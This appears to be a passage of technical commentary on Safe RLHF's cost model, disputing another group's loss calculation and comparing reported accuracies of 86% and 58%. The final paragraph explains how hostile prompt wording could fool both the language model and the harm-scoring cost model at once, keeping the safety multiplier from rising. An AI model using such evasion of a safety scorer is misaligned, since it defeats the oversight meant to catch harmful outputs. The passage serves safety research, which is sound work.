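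They blame the original cost model's errors on its ranking term. Five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, and they calculate that this imbalance can push a harmless answer's score above zero. But the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both answers' labels in every comparison, so the comparisons do not outnumber the label terms. With equal numbers of the two terms, the harmless answer in that calculation would score −0.45, correctly below zero.

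The two groups also report different accuracies for that cost model. Dai and colleagues report that it classifies about 86% of answers correctly. Pandit and colleagues found that it labelled 422 of 466 harmless answers as harmful but missed none of 534 harmful ones, for an overall accuracy of 58%. A different cut-off between safe and unsafe could produce this gap. If the cost model really is that strict, Safe RLHF's unsafe answers to hostile prompts are more likely to come from a lack of similar prompts in training than from a failure to recognise harm.

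Hostile wording can cause both kinds of error at once, because the cost model takes the prompt as input along with the answer. If attacks are added to the training prompts, wording that misleads the language model may also lower the harm score, so the multiplier may not rise.
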